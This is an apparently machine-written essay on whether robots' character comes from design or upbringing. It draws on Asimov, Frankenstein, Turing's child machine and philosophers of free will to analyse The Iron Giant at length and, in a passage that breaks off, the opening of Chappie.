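# Design and Upbringing in Robot Films: The Iron Giant, Chappie and I Am Mother

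## The question: is a machine's character built or taught?

Stories about artificial beings differ over whether the maker sets a machine's character or the machine learns it from the people around it. Three films contrast these possibilities. In the animated film *The Iron Giant* (1999), a giant robot that is also a weapon learns from a boy. In *Chappie* (2015), a gang of criminals raises a police robot. In *I Am Mother* (2019), a machine raises a human child, so the question of where character comes from applies to both parent and child.

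Both ideas are older than the films. The idea that a machine's character is built in is best known from Isaac Asimov's robot stories of the 1940s. The idea that character is taught goes back at least to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), and in 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that engineers try something like it.

### Rules from the factory

Asimov (1942) first stated the Three Laws of Robotics in full in *Runaround*. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics* traces the First Law alone to "Liar!", a story from the year before. The First Law says that a robot may not hurt a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. The Second says that it must obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third that it must protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with the other two. An engineer in the story describes the Laws as "built most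 deeply into a robot's positronic brain", which is Asimov's invented hardware, so robots do not have to be taught them.

Each Law sets up a "potential" in that brain, a push towards or away from an action, and the stronger push wins. The plot of *Runaround* depends on two pushes being equally strong. Two engineers on Mercury, Powell and Donovan, send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Hours later they find Speedy running in circles round the selenium pool and reciting Gilbert and Sullivan. Powell works out that the push to obey is weak because Donovan gave the order casually. The manufacturer had also strengthened the Third Law in this expensive model, so the push towards self-preservation is unusually strong. Carbon monoxide near the pool can corrode a robot, and the danger grows as Speedy gets closer. Speedy circles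 the pool at the distance where the two pushes are equal.

The engineers first try to drive Speedy off by releasing more carbon monoxide, which only moves the ring. Then Powell walks out into sunlight that will kill him within minutes and calls for help. The First Law outweighs the other two, so Speedy comes to carry him into the shade.

Apart from Donovan's careless phrasing, the trouble comes from a setting that the manufacturer chose, and the cure is a different setting. Nobody thinks of teaching Speedy better. Powell says afterwards that the runaround was not the robot's fault, which makes sense if character comes from the factory, since the manufacturer is then responsible for it. In a passage that Roger Clarke quotes on his website, Asimov, probably with Victor Frankenstein in mind, described his robots as "machines designed by engineers, not pseudo-men created by blasphemers".

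### A character formed by treatment

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, Victor makes a living being and then abandons it in disgust. When they meet again on an Alpine glacier, Victor correctly believes that the creature has killed his young brother. The creature says that he was once benevolent but "misery made me a fiend", and he promises to be virtuous again if Victor makes him happy.

In the 1818 text hosted by Project Gutenberg, he goes on to describe how he learned from people who did not mean to teach him. An old man runs from him, and villagers stone him. He hides in a hovel against the wall of a cottage and watches the family inside, a blind father and two grown children, through a chink. At night he steals their food, until he notices that they are hungry too and that the young people sometimes go without so that their father can eat. He then lives on berries and nuts instead, and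 begins to cut their firewood in secret. He learns to talk by listening to them, starting with "fire", "milk", "bread" and "wood". He can also pick out other words, including "good", but cannot yet understand or apply them.

Victor half accepts the creature's argument. He recalls that he felt for the first time that a creator has duties to his creature, and that he should have made him happy before complaining of his wickedness. But the creature is a killer who wants something from Victor, and his own story gives upbringing less credit than his argument does. If he was benevolent before anyone had treated him well or badly, then he was made that way. The sight of the old man comforting his daughter moves him at once, though nobody has taught him to be moved. He also reproaches Victor for making him so hideous. Villagers reach for stones because of his appearance, so Victor's workmanship partly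 decided how the world would bring him up.

In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing (1950) asked whether a machine could pass for a human in written conversation, and in the last part he considered how to build one that could. He thought the program would need about a billion digits. He wrote about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people would need about fifty years, so writing an adult mind by hand looked impractical. He identified three things that produce an adult mind: its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that one would not call education. He therefore suggested programming a child's mind and educating it.

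Turing proposed building a child machine and teaching it. He supposed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped that the mechanism would be slight enough to program easily. He did not expect the first attempt to work. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another and compare. Turing likened this to evolution, with the machine's structure as heredity, changes to it as mutation, and the experimenter's judgment as natural selection. It should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can usually think of a change that will help.

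Turing remarked that one could hardly send the machine to school without the other children making fun of it. Its teacher could use punishments and rewards, which he defined without reference to feelings. The builder arranges the machine so that a punishment signal makes whatever happened shortly before it less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes whatever led up to it more likely. Turing had taught one such machine "a few things", but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

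Turing also saw that teaching by reward and punishment conveys little information. If the teacher has no other means of communication, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments, since each one carries at most one bit in modern terms. A child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would end up very sore. Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels through which the teacher could give orders in some language. In one version, the machine stores sentences and classifies them by status. One stored sentence is that everything the teacher says is true. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine infers that the order is well established. It is built to act on any well-established order, so it starts the homework.

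Turing's idea concerned only intelligence, but later authors extended it to morals. Urbanomic's *After the Machine Child* traces the idea forward to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described intelligent machines as children of our minds that would "share our goals and values". The films use the idea in this wider sense.

### Values, beliefs and where values come from

The homework machine can act only if it has sentences on file and is built to turn some of them into action. People have a similar division, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* explains by direction of fit. A belief ought to match the world and is false if it doesn't, while a desire is satisfied only when the world matches it. Values, which are what an agent cares about and will act for, belong with desires rather than beliefs.

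Suppose a man leaves a supermarket, gets into a grey hatchback that he mistakes for his own, finds that his key fits, and drives off. On the security camera he looks exactly like a thief. But in English law, under *Theft Act 1968, Section 2* (1968), a person who takes property believing that he has a legal right to it does not act dishonestly. He also differs from a thief in how he would respond to the truth. If someone told him whose car it was, he would bring it back, whereas a thief would have known all along that it wasn't his. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a man who never checks may care too little about other people's cars, but it is sharp enough to matter for any machine with a guardian. Turing's pupil believes whatever its teacher says, so a lying teacher could get it to do a great deal of harm without changing any of its values.

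A machine's values might come from its design or its upbringing. *Design* is whatever the builders put into a machine before anyone teaches it, including reflexes, drives and the ability to learn as well as explicit rules like Asimov's. *Upbringing* is what a machine or a child takes from those who look after it, whether through instruction, example, affection, punishment or deceit. The stones thrown at Shelley's creature in the village belong with Turing's "other experience" rather than upbringing. The creature arguably had no upbringing, since he only watched someone else's.

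*Selection* means getting the desired values by keeping the individuals that pass a test and discarding the rest. Turing's experimenter does this with child machines, though he selects for how well they learn. Selection is easy to confuse with teaching because both can end with a well-behaved pupil, but a dog breeder who keeps only the gentle puppies has not made any of them gentler.

*Choice* means that an agent endorses or rejects its own tendencies. Shelley's creature seems to make a choice when he gives up stealing after seeing whom it hurts. But on the glacier he talks as if he had none, and says Victor will decide whether he lives harmlessly or becomes a scourge. Choice is the hardest of the four to establish, because whatever leads an agent to endorse or reject a tendency must itself have come from somewhere. If a robot rejects its programming because it loves peace, we still have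 to explain where that love came from.

### How much is nature and how much nurture

The question of how much each possible source contributed to a single individual's character often has no answer. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the standard illustration in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974). If two men build a wall and each lays bricks, we can count the bricks and divide the credit. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, we can't work out how much of the wall each man built by comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of brick.

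A machine can learn only what its design lets it learn, and a design for learning yields very little until the machine has some experience to learn from. Turing's rewards, for example, work only because the builder has wired the machine to repeat what came before a reward signal.

What one can study is how individuals differ, and even there the answers hold only locally. Imagine that a firm sells two models of robot, that each robot goes to a kind or a cruel guardian, and that an observer later marks its conduct out of ten:

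| | Kind guardian | Cruel guardian |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 | 2 |
| Model B | 6 | 6 |

The usual statistical method, which Lewontin was criticising, splits each robot's distance from the average into parts for design, environment, the interaction of the two, and chance. With equal numbers of robots in all four boxes, the average mark is 5.75, and a Model A with a kind guardian scores 3.25 above it. Model A as a whole averages 5.5, so design gets −0.25. Robots with kind guardians average 7.5, so upbringing gets 1.75, and the remaining 1.75 goes to the interaction. By this method, design appears to have slightly lowered the mark of the best-behaved robot in the table, although Model B never gets above 6. The shares also depend on the sample, because all the differences in conduct go with the model if every guardian is kind, and with the guardian if the firm sells only Model A.

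Lewontin preferred to work with the table itself, or its biological equivalent, which he called the norm of reaction. This lists what each genetic type becomes in each environment. Such a table shows what would change if we swapped the guardian or the model.

The answer is not always "some of each", a formula that Pinker (2004) attacks as lazy in *Why Nature & Nurture Won't Go Away*. The difference in language between people in England and people in Japan is wholly environmental, since children of any ancestry learn the language they hear equally quickly. Psychiatrists once blamed autism on cold mothers, but on Pinker's account the mothers deserve none of the blame. He also reports that in most studies of adult personality and intelligence, growing up in the same home makes little or no difference, except in cases of extreme neglect or abuse. These examples concern differences between people,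 so they are compatible with Lewontin's point about the single case.

Pinker also rejects the doctrine of the blank slate, which, applied to morals, holds that a mind starts without moral tendencies and gets them all from experience. According to Wikipedia's *Nature versus nurture*, the doctrine is usually traced to John Locke's *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). Pinker replies that learning requires innate circuitry. This rules out an empty mind, but a mind could have circuitry for learning and still have no moral tendencies. For humans, he argues more directly, drawing on the philosopher Peter Singer, that normal people in every society show some sympathy for others, though by default it extends only to their family, clan or village. Turing's notebook is closer to a blank slate, but someone still has to decide what will count as a punishment for the machine, which gives it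 something to avoid before its first lesson.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) reports almost universal agreement among philosophers that the everyday notion of innateness does not fit with biology and psychology, and some think scientists should drop the distinction. The distinction is easier to draw for a robot in a story than for an animal, because the robot usually leaves its workshop on a particular day, and a viewer can ask what was in it by then. To find out what its upbringing added, the viewer would also need to see the same model raised by someone else.

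## The Iron Giant: a weapon that learns from a boy

The director Brad Bird based *The Iron Giant* on *The Iron Man* (1968), a short children's novel by the English poet Ted Hughes. In the book, a metal man of unknown origin falls off a cliff and breaks apart, and his pieces find one another and put him back together. He goes inland and eats the farmers' tractors. The farmers dig a pit, cover it and leave a lorry there as bait. A boy named Hogarth lures the Iron Man into the pit, where the farmers bury him alive. After he escapes, Hogarth takes him to a scrapyard to eat his fill, and the Iron Man promises not to trouble the locals as long as they leave him alone.

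In the second half, a dragon big enough to cover Australia lands there and demands living things to eat. Human armies cannot hurt it, so the Iron Man challenges it to a contest in which he lies in burning petroleum, the dragon bears the heat of the sun, and the first to give in loses. After two rounds the dragon surrenders. It turns out to be a peaceful star spirit that came to Earth because the sights and sounds of human warfare had excited it. The Iron Man orders it to sing to the Earth from the sky, and the music brings lasting peace.

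Hughes's Iron Man gets no moral education. He stops eating tractors because Hogarth has found him a better meal. According to TV Tropes, a fan-edited catalogue of storytelling devices, he fights the dragon only because Hogarth points out that without people there would be no scrap metal. He behaves better without any visible change in what he cares about. The dragon is a better example of a character changed by the conduct of others, since it was peaceful until it noticed people fighting.

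Bird left the book's dragon out of the film. In *Brad Bird Talks 'Iron Giant' 10th Anniversary* (2009), he told Desowitz that he loved the book, but that about halfway through, the story turned from the boy and the giant to a contest with a "Giant Space Bat". Warner Bros. had been planning an animated musical with songs by Pete Townshend of the Who. Bird wanted to go in another direction and asked the executives, "What if a gun had a soul and didn't want to be a gun?"

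While Bird was working on *The Simpsons*, his sister Susan's husband shot her dead. In *The Giant's Dream*, a 2016 documentary about the film, Bird says that whoever shoots a person also kills a part of everyone who loves that person (quoted in Puchko 2018). According to Puchko, the documentary first revealed that her death was connected to his pitch. Bird had described the pitch to Miller (1999), in *Lean, Mean Fighting Machine*, and ten years later to Desowitz, without mentioning his sister. But he dedicated the film to her as well as to Hughes, so he had connected it with her by the time it was released.

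The Iron Man of the book has no weapons, so the gun in the pitch was Bird's addition. He also moved the story to Maine in 1957, during the Cold War, and added the beatnik artist Dean, the frightened government agent Kent Mansley, and the army. In Bird's first version, the United States and Russia fired nuclear missiles at each other and the Giant died stopping them. His co-writer Tim McCanlies recalled in the Austin Chronicle's *Building The Iron Giant* arguing for a single missile, with paranoia as the enemy, and for letting the Giant reassemble himself as the Iron Man does in the book.

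"Hogarth is the parent, and the Giant is the child," Bird said in a 1999 interview that Cartoon Research quotes. Hogarth is nine years old. His father is dead, his mother works late as a waitress, and he often brings home stray animals. Bird named *Frankenstein* among the film's antecedents, along with *Terminator 2*, in which a boy teaches a killing machine not to kill. Hogarth at first runs away from the Giant, as Victor Frankenstein does from the creature he has made, but he comes back.

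### Superman, the deer and the soul

Hogarth comes back because he hears the Giant in pain. The Giant has tried to eat an electricity substation and is tangled in the live cables, and Hogarth shuts off the power. When they next meet, the Giant lifts a fist over the boy's head, then opens it to show him the switch. TV Tropes interprets this as a thank-you. Soon afterwards the Giant eats some railway track, tries to repair it as a train approaches, and is still working when the train hits him. Hogarth has hardly taught him anything yet, so the Giant must already have been capable of gratitude and gentleness before they met.

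Hogarth hides the Giant in a barn and shows him some comic books. One is about Superman. In a speech recorded on the Warner Bros. Entertainment Wiki, Hogarth explains that Superman also crash-landed on Earth without knowing what he was doing, but uses his powers only for good. Another comic is about Atomo, a villainous giant robot who fires beams at buildings. The Giant looks much more like Atomo, but Hogarth compares him to Superman.

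Hogarth teaches the Giant through fictional examples. He gives him an ideal and the belief that he is already the kind of person who could live up to it. The belief is a guess, since Hogarth has no idea what is inside the Giant. Portland Mercury's *This Is Why The Iron Giant Isn't the Best Superman Movie Ever* (2014) adds that Hogarth himself enjoys Superman mainly as a power fantasy, while the Giant finds an ideal of hope in him. If so, the Giant learns more from Superman than Hogarth knew he was teaching.

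The Giant's next lesson comes by accident. Walking in the woods, he meets a stag and almost touches it before it senses hunters and bolts. The hunters shoot it. He finds it dead and nudges it, but it doesn't respond, and Hogarth tells him that guns kill. The Giant learns mostly facts here: living things can die, they do not come back to life, and guns can kill them. Nobody has to teach him to be upset, just as nobody had to teach Frankenstein's creature to be moved by the old man and his daughter. When the Giant notices the hunters' gun, his eyes briefly turn red and their pupils narrow before he recovers, a detail that is easy to miss on a first viewing.

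That evening in Dean's scrapyard, Hogarth tries to comfort the Giant, in a conversation Monahan Huntley transcribes in *The Iron Giant*. Hogarth says that it is bad to kill but not bad to die. The Giant asks whether Hogarth will die, and Hogarth says yes, someday. The Giant asks whether he will die too, and Hogarth doesn't know, because the Giant is made of metal. But Hogarth tells him that he has feelings and thinks about things, so he has a soul, and souls don't die.

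This argument is shaky. Hogarth got the part about souls from his mother, and he gives no reason for thinking that killing is bad. The Giant accepts it anyway, as most children accept their first moral principles, and it fits the distress he already feels about the deer. Bird told Desowitz that his favourite moment in making the film was when the lead crew members watched a rough version of this scene and began to cry. He pointed out that the Giant starts the scene lying on scrap metal, or dead machines, and ends it on his back looking at the stars.

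### The toy gun, the rescue and the battle

Mansley brings the army to the scrapyard the next day, and Dean passes the Giant off as one of his sculptures. After the soldiers leave, Hogarth plays with a toy gun and casts the Giant as Atomo. The Giant refuses the part, puts a metal S on his chest and announces "I Superman!" When Hogarth points the toy at him, the Giant's eyes turn red and fire beams. Dean knocks Hogarth out of the way just in time.

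This scene separates what the builders put into the Giant from what he has learned. He has just chosen the hero's role over the villain's, he is fond of Hogarth, and he knows that they are playing. His beams fire anyway, because the mechanism reacts to something shaped like a gun. The fan-written Iron Giant Wiki's *The Iron Giant* notes that he afterwards looks around for Hogarth as if the boy had vanished, so he may not know what he did. Nobody on Earth taught him this reaction, and lessons about Superman have not changed it.

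Dean at first judges the Giant by his reflex alone, calling him a weapon, "A big gun that walks". The Giant protests that he is not a gun, throws down the S he wore as Superman and runs away towards the town. Dean sees the toy gun on the ground only after this, and realises that the Giant was defending himself.

In town, two boys are about to fall from a high balcony, and the Giant runs to catch them. Hogarth is not there to prompt him, and Dean has just called him a machine for killing people, which gives him an excuse to stop trying to be Superman. The rescue is better evidence of his values than anything he did in the scrapyard while Hogarth was teaching him. When Hogarth catches up, the Giant tells him, "I am not a gun," and seconds later an army shell hits him in the back.

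The Giant does not shoot back. He runs with Hogarth in his hands, falls off a cliff, discovers rockets in his feet, and tries to shake off two fighter jets without hurting the pilots. His reflex to shoot back evidently has limits, and protecting Hogarth seems to outweigh it, much as the stronger of two conflicting impulses wins in Asimov's robots.

A missile brings them down, and Hogarth lies unconscious on the ground. The Giant nudges him as he nudged the deer, and again gets no response. When the soldiers resume firing, he changes into a much less human shape, with cannon for arms and tentacles rising from his back. Steve Markowski, who supervised the Giant's animation, told Keyframe Magazine that Bird had asked for the cobra-headed machines of *The War of the Worlds*. The Giant destroys tanks with ease. The crew of one gets out just before he vaporises it, so the audience doesn't have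 to ask whether he could still be Superman if he had killed them.

In the toy-gun scene, the Giant's design overrides his upbringing, and he attacks without a motive. In the battle, he attacks because he loves Hogarth and believes that the soldiers have killed him. He recognises death because he saw the deer, and he knows that guns cause it because Hogarth told him so. His upbringing therefore gave him a reason to use the weapons his builders had installed, although he might still have fired at the tanks if he had never met Hogarth.

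The Giant wrongly believes that Hogarth is dead, and Mansley has lied to the general that the Giant killed a child. Both sides are fighting over the death of the same boy, who is alive, and either could stop if someone told it the truth, even if its values didn't improve.

Hogarth wakes up and stands in front of the Giant's raised gun. He repeats that it is bad to kill and that guns kill. Then he says that the Giant doesn't have to be a gun: "You are what you choose to be." He tells the Giant to choose. The Giant says Hogarth's name and puts his weapons away. Hogarth had heard the line about choosing from Dean earlier in the film, after drinking too much espresso and complaining about the bullies at school.

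The scene does not clearly show that the Giant stops because of Hogarth's speech about choice. He was attacking because he thought Hogarth was dead, and he learns that Hogarth is alive at the same time as he hears the speech. Perhaps the speech persuaded him, or perhaps he would have stopped whatever Hogarth said.

Mansley then grabs the radio and orders a submarine to launch a nuclear missile at the Giant, forgetting that he and the Giant are both in the middle of town. Hogarth explains to the Giant that everyone is going to die. The Giant's response is more telling because by now his anger has gone, nobody is attacking him, and he could presumably fly away. He says "I fix", then tells Hogarth to stay and not follow him, in nearly the same words Hogarth had used to try to stop the Giant following him home. On the way up he remembers the line about choosing. He says "Superman", closes his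 eyes and flies into the missile.

The Giant's design also helps him save Rockwell, since he could not reach the missile without his rockets. But he has weapons that can vaporise a tank, and he does not try them on the missile. The film never explains why. A collision may simply make a better ending, but it also fits his decision not to be a gun.

It is less clear how much the Giant expects to lose. He has already put himself back together after being hit by a train, and Hogarth has assured him that souls don't die. If he expects to survive, his sacrifice is less brave than it looks, like that of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade he believes is a dud. But he says goodbye, so he at least thinks he may not return. Months later, his parts crawl towards his head on a glacier in Iceland. Bird told Miller that the ending was an abstract way of saying that souls don't die, which confirms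 what Hogarth told the Giant.

### The dent in his head

A simpler explanation for the Giant's character is damage to his head. He arrives with a dent in the left side of his head and no memory of his purpose. Dirks, in *Greatest Film Scenes and Moments*, describes him as an interstellar weapon whose nature changed when he crashed into the sea. According to the Iron Giant Wiki, the dent blocks a protocol for invading planets, which leaves him free to be curious and kind. If this is correct, much of what the film attributes to Hogarth is due to the crash.

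The film gives some support to the idea. When the Giant loses his temper with the army, the dent pops out, and his full arsenal appears only after that. The animators evidently wanted viewers to connect the damage with his forgotten purpose.

But the damage did not switch off all of the Giant's programming. While the dent was still there, his eyes turned red at the hunters' gun, and he fired at the toy gun. The dent can have blocked at most his memory and his heavier weapons, since his reflex to react to guns kept working.

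The Giant's behavior after the repair is a bigger problem for the theory. He puts his weapons away within minutes, then saves a town, his most generous act in the film. If he had been kind only because the dent was blocking something, he should have kept fighting when Hogarth woke up, or at least had no interest in saving anyone. The dent never comes back, so whatever the lessons did to him survived the repair, and the damage cannot be all that keeps him good.

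A weaker version of the theory, that the dent may have made the lessons possible, is harder to dismiss. With its orders intact, the Giant might have burned down Rockwell before anyone could teach it anything. Because it had forgotten them, it could stay in a barn long enough to acquire values that held when the orders came back. The film fits this version well but does not prove it. Proof would also require an undamaged Giant who met Hogarth and a damaged one who did not. With those two cases and the Giant of the film, a viewer could begin to fill in a table like Lewontin's for the two models of robot.

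Neither version explains why the Giant is so pleasant after the crash. Losing its orders would not by itself make a machine grateful or gentle with deer, and could have left it lying inert in the sea. Either the builders gave their weapon a friendly disposition underneath its orders, which seems odd, or the film rests on the assumption that anyone who has forgotten what he is for will behave like a nice child. The second is more likely. This assumption is close to what Frankenstein's creature says about himself, that he was benevolent until people made him miserable. It differs from the idea of the blank slate because the Giant has good tendencies from the start.

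### What the dream adds

Bird deliberately left the Giant's origin unexplained in the 1999 film. He told Miller that people at Warner Bros. had asked about it early on, but he thought any answer would raise more questions until the film was about "a warrior race of robots" instead of a boy and a metal man. He also wanted the Giant, like human beings, not to know where he came from or why he was here.

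Bird chose not to explain the Giant's origin, but he did plan one glimpse of it and was sorry to lose it. In a dream after the conversation about souls, the Giant was to see a war and a planet full of robots like himself, mixed with scenes from his time on Earth, such as the deer and Hogarth turning off the power. Some of the images would have suggested that he had been in a convoy of these robots, got loose, and floated through space until he landed on Earth. Jeffrey Lynch, the head of story, told Keyframe Magazine that the dream was to appear on Dean's television and terrify him, and that they dropped it because the production ran out of time and money.

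The 2015 re-release, the Signature Edition, restored the scene. According to Cartoon Brew's *Ken Duncan Talks About Creating New Scenes for ‘The Iron Giant’*, Duncan's studio made the scene and another short one from the original storyboards, and the two total about two minutes.

The dream suggests that the Giant was built for conquest. The robots in it are marching, and Lynch describes the Giant's original purpose as that of "a planet killer", so the reflex that Dean noticed is only the defensive part of the design. In the 1999 cut, which lacks the dream, viewers can believe Dean's conclusion that the Giant only ever defends himself, and the builders might have been peaceful people who wanted a well-armed guard. With the dream included, Hogarth's lessons have more to overcome than he or Dean realises. The Giant may also have destroyed planets before, in which case Hogarth was wrong to compare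 him to someone who had never used his powers for evil.

The dream doesn't settle why the Giant is different now. Collider's *The Iron Giant Review* (2015) complains that the sequence raises more questions than it answers, including whether he left the other robots behind. This matters for the theory about the dent. If he fell out of the convoy by accident and hit his head, Hogarth got his chance through luck. If he deserted, he had already turned against his purpose before they met, and Hogarth deserves less credit. Bird said that the sequence was open to several interpretations, "like a dream is". It is also unreliable evidence of the Giant's past, since it mixes the war with recent events in the woods.

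### Can anyone choose who to be?

In the film, the Giant becomes who he is through his own choice, not because of his builders or Hogarth. Dean tells Hogarth, and Hogarth tells the Giant, that "you are who you choose to be".

The philosopher Galen Strawson set out a well-known difficulty for any such answer in "The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility" (1994). He argues that people act as they do because of the way they are, including their character and values. To be truly responsible for an action, a person must therefore be truly responsible for being that way, at least in the mental respects that matter. That requires having chosen to be that way, consciously and for reasons. But a person who chooses for reasons must already have some principles to choose by, say P1. To be responsible for choosing by P1, the person must have chosen P1 too, using earlier principles P2, and so on without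 end. No one can complete an endless series of choices, so no one is ultimately responsible for the way they are.

Strawson allows that people make choices and sometimes change themselves, but he argues that how they set about changing, and how well it goes, depends on what they were like beforehand. It doesn't help if some of the steps happen by chance. If a random event in the Giant's head had made him prefer Superman to Atomo, he would have been lucky, but he would have had no more control over his preference than before.

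The series is unusually easy to follow in the Giant's case because he has been on Earth for such a short time. When Hogarth tells him to choose, he has to base his choice on what he already has, which is a comic-book hero, a rule against killing and an attachment to Hogarth. These are his P1, and he got them in the barn, the woods and the scrapyard, where he had little to choose from. He took to Superman because of a gentleness he had shown before he had heard of the character, and that gentleness came from the builders, the crash or both. Within two or three steps, the series reaches something the Giant did not choose.

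If the line means that people make their own characters from scratch, Strawson's argument defeats it. A more modest reading can draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which distinguishes first-order desires, to do or have things, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. A man may want a cigarette and also want not to want one. The important second-order desires are what Frankfurt calls volitions, in which someone wants a particular desire to move him to act. Frankfurt calls a creature a "wanton" if it has no such volitions and follows whichever desire is strongest without caring which it is.

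His main example is a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug but also wants to stay off it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug, he can truthfully say that the force that made him do it was not his own, even though it was inside him, because he has sided with the other desire and made it more truly his. On this account, a person's will is free when the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by.

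"I am not a gun" makes sense as a Frankfurt-style volition, though it is false as a description of the Giant's equipment, since he is full of guns. The Giant is saying which of the things inside him he endorses, and firing at people is not one of them. The toy gun sets off a reflex, which puts him in a position like the addict's, or a more innocent one, since a reflex is hardly even a desire. The Iron Giant Wiki goes further and speculates that the Giant is a living creature inside a metal suit that does the shooting. The film gives no reason to believe this. Frankfurt's account explains why a fan might want to, but it also makes the suit unnecessary, because a person can have something in his machinery that he doesn't endorse.

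The Giant knows so few words that one can reasonably doubt whether he has desires about his desires. The best evidence that he does is his shame. After firing at Hogarth, he throws away his S badge, as if he felt he had not earned it. A wanton, who has no desires about his desires, could regret the damage but would have no reason to think himself unworthy of the badge.

Frankfurt's account fits the battle less well. While the Giant is destroying tanks, he shows no sign of wishing he weren't, so the reflex is not forcing him to act against his will. He is furious and wants to hurt the people he thinks killed his friend. For a few minutes he has either forgotten or dropped the volition he announced to Hogarth just before the army opened fire. When he lowers his weapons, he is again acting on his desire not to kill. The strongest case for calling him free comes when he flies at the missile,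 because he is doing what he wants to do for a reason he is glad to act on.

Gary Watson raised a well-known objection to this in "Free Agency" (1975). A second-order desire is only another desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person any more than the first-order desire it opposes. If it needs support from a third-order desire, the regress starts again. Frankfurt answers that a person can commit himself decisively and stop. In a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compares this to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and is satisfied can stop without being arbitrary, because he sees no reason to go on. The Giant seems to be satisfied in this sense when he says "Superman".

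This stops the regress of endorsements, but not Strawson's regress. Strawson wanted to know how anyone could be responsible for the principles he chooses by, and a person can be content with principles he did not create. Frankfurt can accept this, because he thinks people can own values they did not create. On his view, what matters is whether someone stands wholeheartedly behind his desires, however he came by them.

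Bird's explanation of the line is closer to Frankfurt than the line itself is. He told Desowitz that people have dark and light sides and that their lives are "defined by which side we act on". In this version, both sides exist before anyone chooses, so the Giant has to choose between tendencies that other people gave him rather than invent himself. The film convincingly shows him making that choice.

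But the side he takes depends on who reaches him first. Suppose Mansley had found him in the substation and turned off the power. Mansley tells Hogarth over ice cream that since Americans did not build the Giant, they should assume the worst and blow him up. If the Giant had learned morality from Mansley and thought better of Atomo, he might have come to see his weapons as the best thing about him. He could then have wholeheartedly endorsed the reflex that makes him fire at anything shaped like a gun, and by Frankfurt's standard he would have been just as truly himself.

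## Chappie: a police robot raised by criminals

In Neill Blomkamp's *Chappie* (2015), three armed robbers in Johannesburg get hold of a robot with the mind of a small child, and they need its help to rob a security van within days. In a 2017 Den of Geek interview, *Looking back at Chappie, with director Neill Blomkamp*, Blomkamp listed nature versus nurture among the film's themes. His interviewer thought many critics had missed the film's point about how "an innocent creature is the product of its environment".

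Blomkamp grew up in South Africa and had already directed *District 9* and *Elysium*. He wrote *Chappie* in two weeks with his wife, Terri Tatchell. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *Chappie* calls the film a remake of *Tetra Vaal*, his early short about a police robot, and traces both to Paul Verhoeven's *RoboCop*. Wētā Workshop, the effects company that designed and built the robots, describes the film's subject as nature versus nurture. Sharlto Copley acted Chappie's scenes with the rest of the cast, and animators then replaced him with a computer-generated robot.

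In the film, the weapons company Tetravaal sells humanoid police robots, called Scouts, to the city. Their designer, Deon Wilson, spends his spare time writing a program that would give a robot a mind like a person's, with feelings and opinions. The head of the company, Michelle Bradley, won't let him try it on a Scout, so he steals Scout 22, which the company is about to crush, and the guard key, a device needed to change a Scout's software. The robot's battery will last about five days, and nobody can replace it because a grenade has fused it to the chassis.

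The robbers, Ninja, Yolandi and Amerika, owe 20 million rand to a gangster called Hippo. According to RetroZap's *Chappie (2015)*, they kidnap Deon to get a switch that will turn the police robots off. He tells them he has no such switch, but they find the broken Scout in his van and force him at gunpoint to get it working for them. The rappers Ninja and Yolandi Visser, of the South African duo Die Antwoord, play two of the robbers under their own stage names.

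Deon loads his program, and the robot wakes up terrified and tries to hide. Deon explains that it is like a baby and will learn faster than any human, but only if somebody teaches it. Du Plooy (2024), in *'Our machines are disturbingly lively, and we ourselves frighteningly inert'*, sees a homage to Turing in this. But Turing expected to try several child machines. Deon has only one, with a REJECT sticker on its forehead, and he has no say in who looks after it. Ninja throws Deon out of the hideout soon after the robot's first words.

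### Three parents

Deon comes back with books, toys and paints, although Ninja has threatened him. He encourages Chappie to paint and makes him promise not to commit crimes. According to the fan site Movie Mistakes, Deon also tells him, "You are made for good." Chappie takes to painting at once. He takes the promise seriously, and when the gang wants him to use a gun, he answers, "I can't shoot people."

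Chappie doesn't accept Deon's authority. Deon expects respect because he is Chappie's maker, but when Chappie finds out about the battery, he asks why his maker built him to die. Deon says that he can't move Chappie to another body, because Chappie is conscious and nobody knows what consciousness is. Chappie looks into it himself and finds a way. Szollosy's *Chappie* (2015), a review for the British magazine *The Psychologist*, compares the robot to an annoying teenager who compulsively defies authority.

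Yolandi is an unlikely mother who suggests shooting Deon when he first arrives at the hideout. Within minutes she coaxes the frightened robot out of hiding, and she names him Chappie because he looks like a happy chappie. She protects him from the rest of the gang, lets him paint, and saves Deon's life when Ninja attacks him over the painting. Critics at Large's *Short Circuit* (2015) sums up her lessons as decency and "faux-spiritualism". She teaches Chappie that there is more to him than his body, an idea he later takes literally. He learns to trust her and goes to her when he is hurt. He doesn't pick up her readiness to have people shot, perhaps because she never deliberately shows him that side of herself.

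Ninja wants a fighter, and the painting infuriates him. To toughen Chappie up, he and Amerika drive him to a lot full of rubbish and leave him there. A group of young men take him for a police robot, realise he is helpless, and attack him with rocks, pipes and a petrol bomb. Strangers judge Chappie by his Scout body, as they judge the creature in *Frankenstein* by his hideous face. Vincent Moore, a rival engineer at Tetravaal whose own robot the police don't want, then catches Chappie, cuts off his arm with an angle grinder and takes the guard key.

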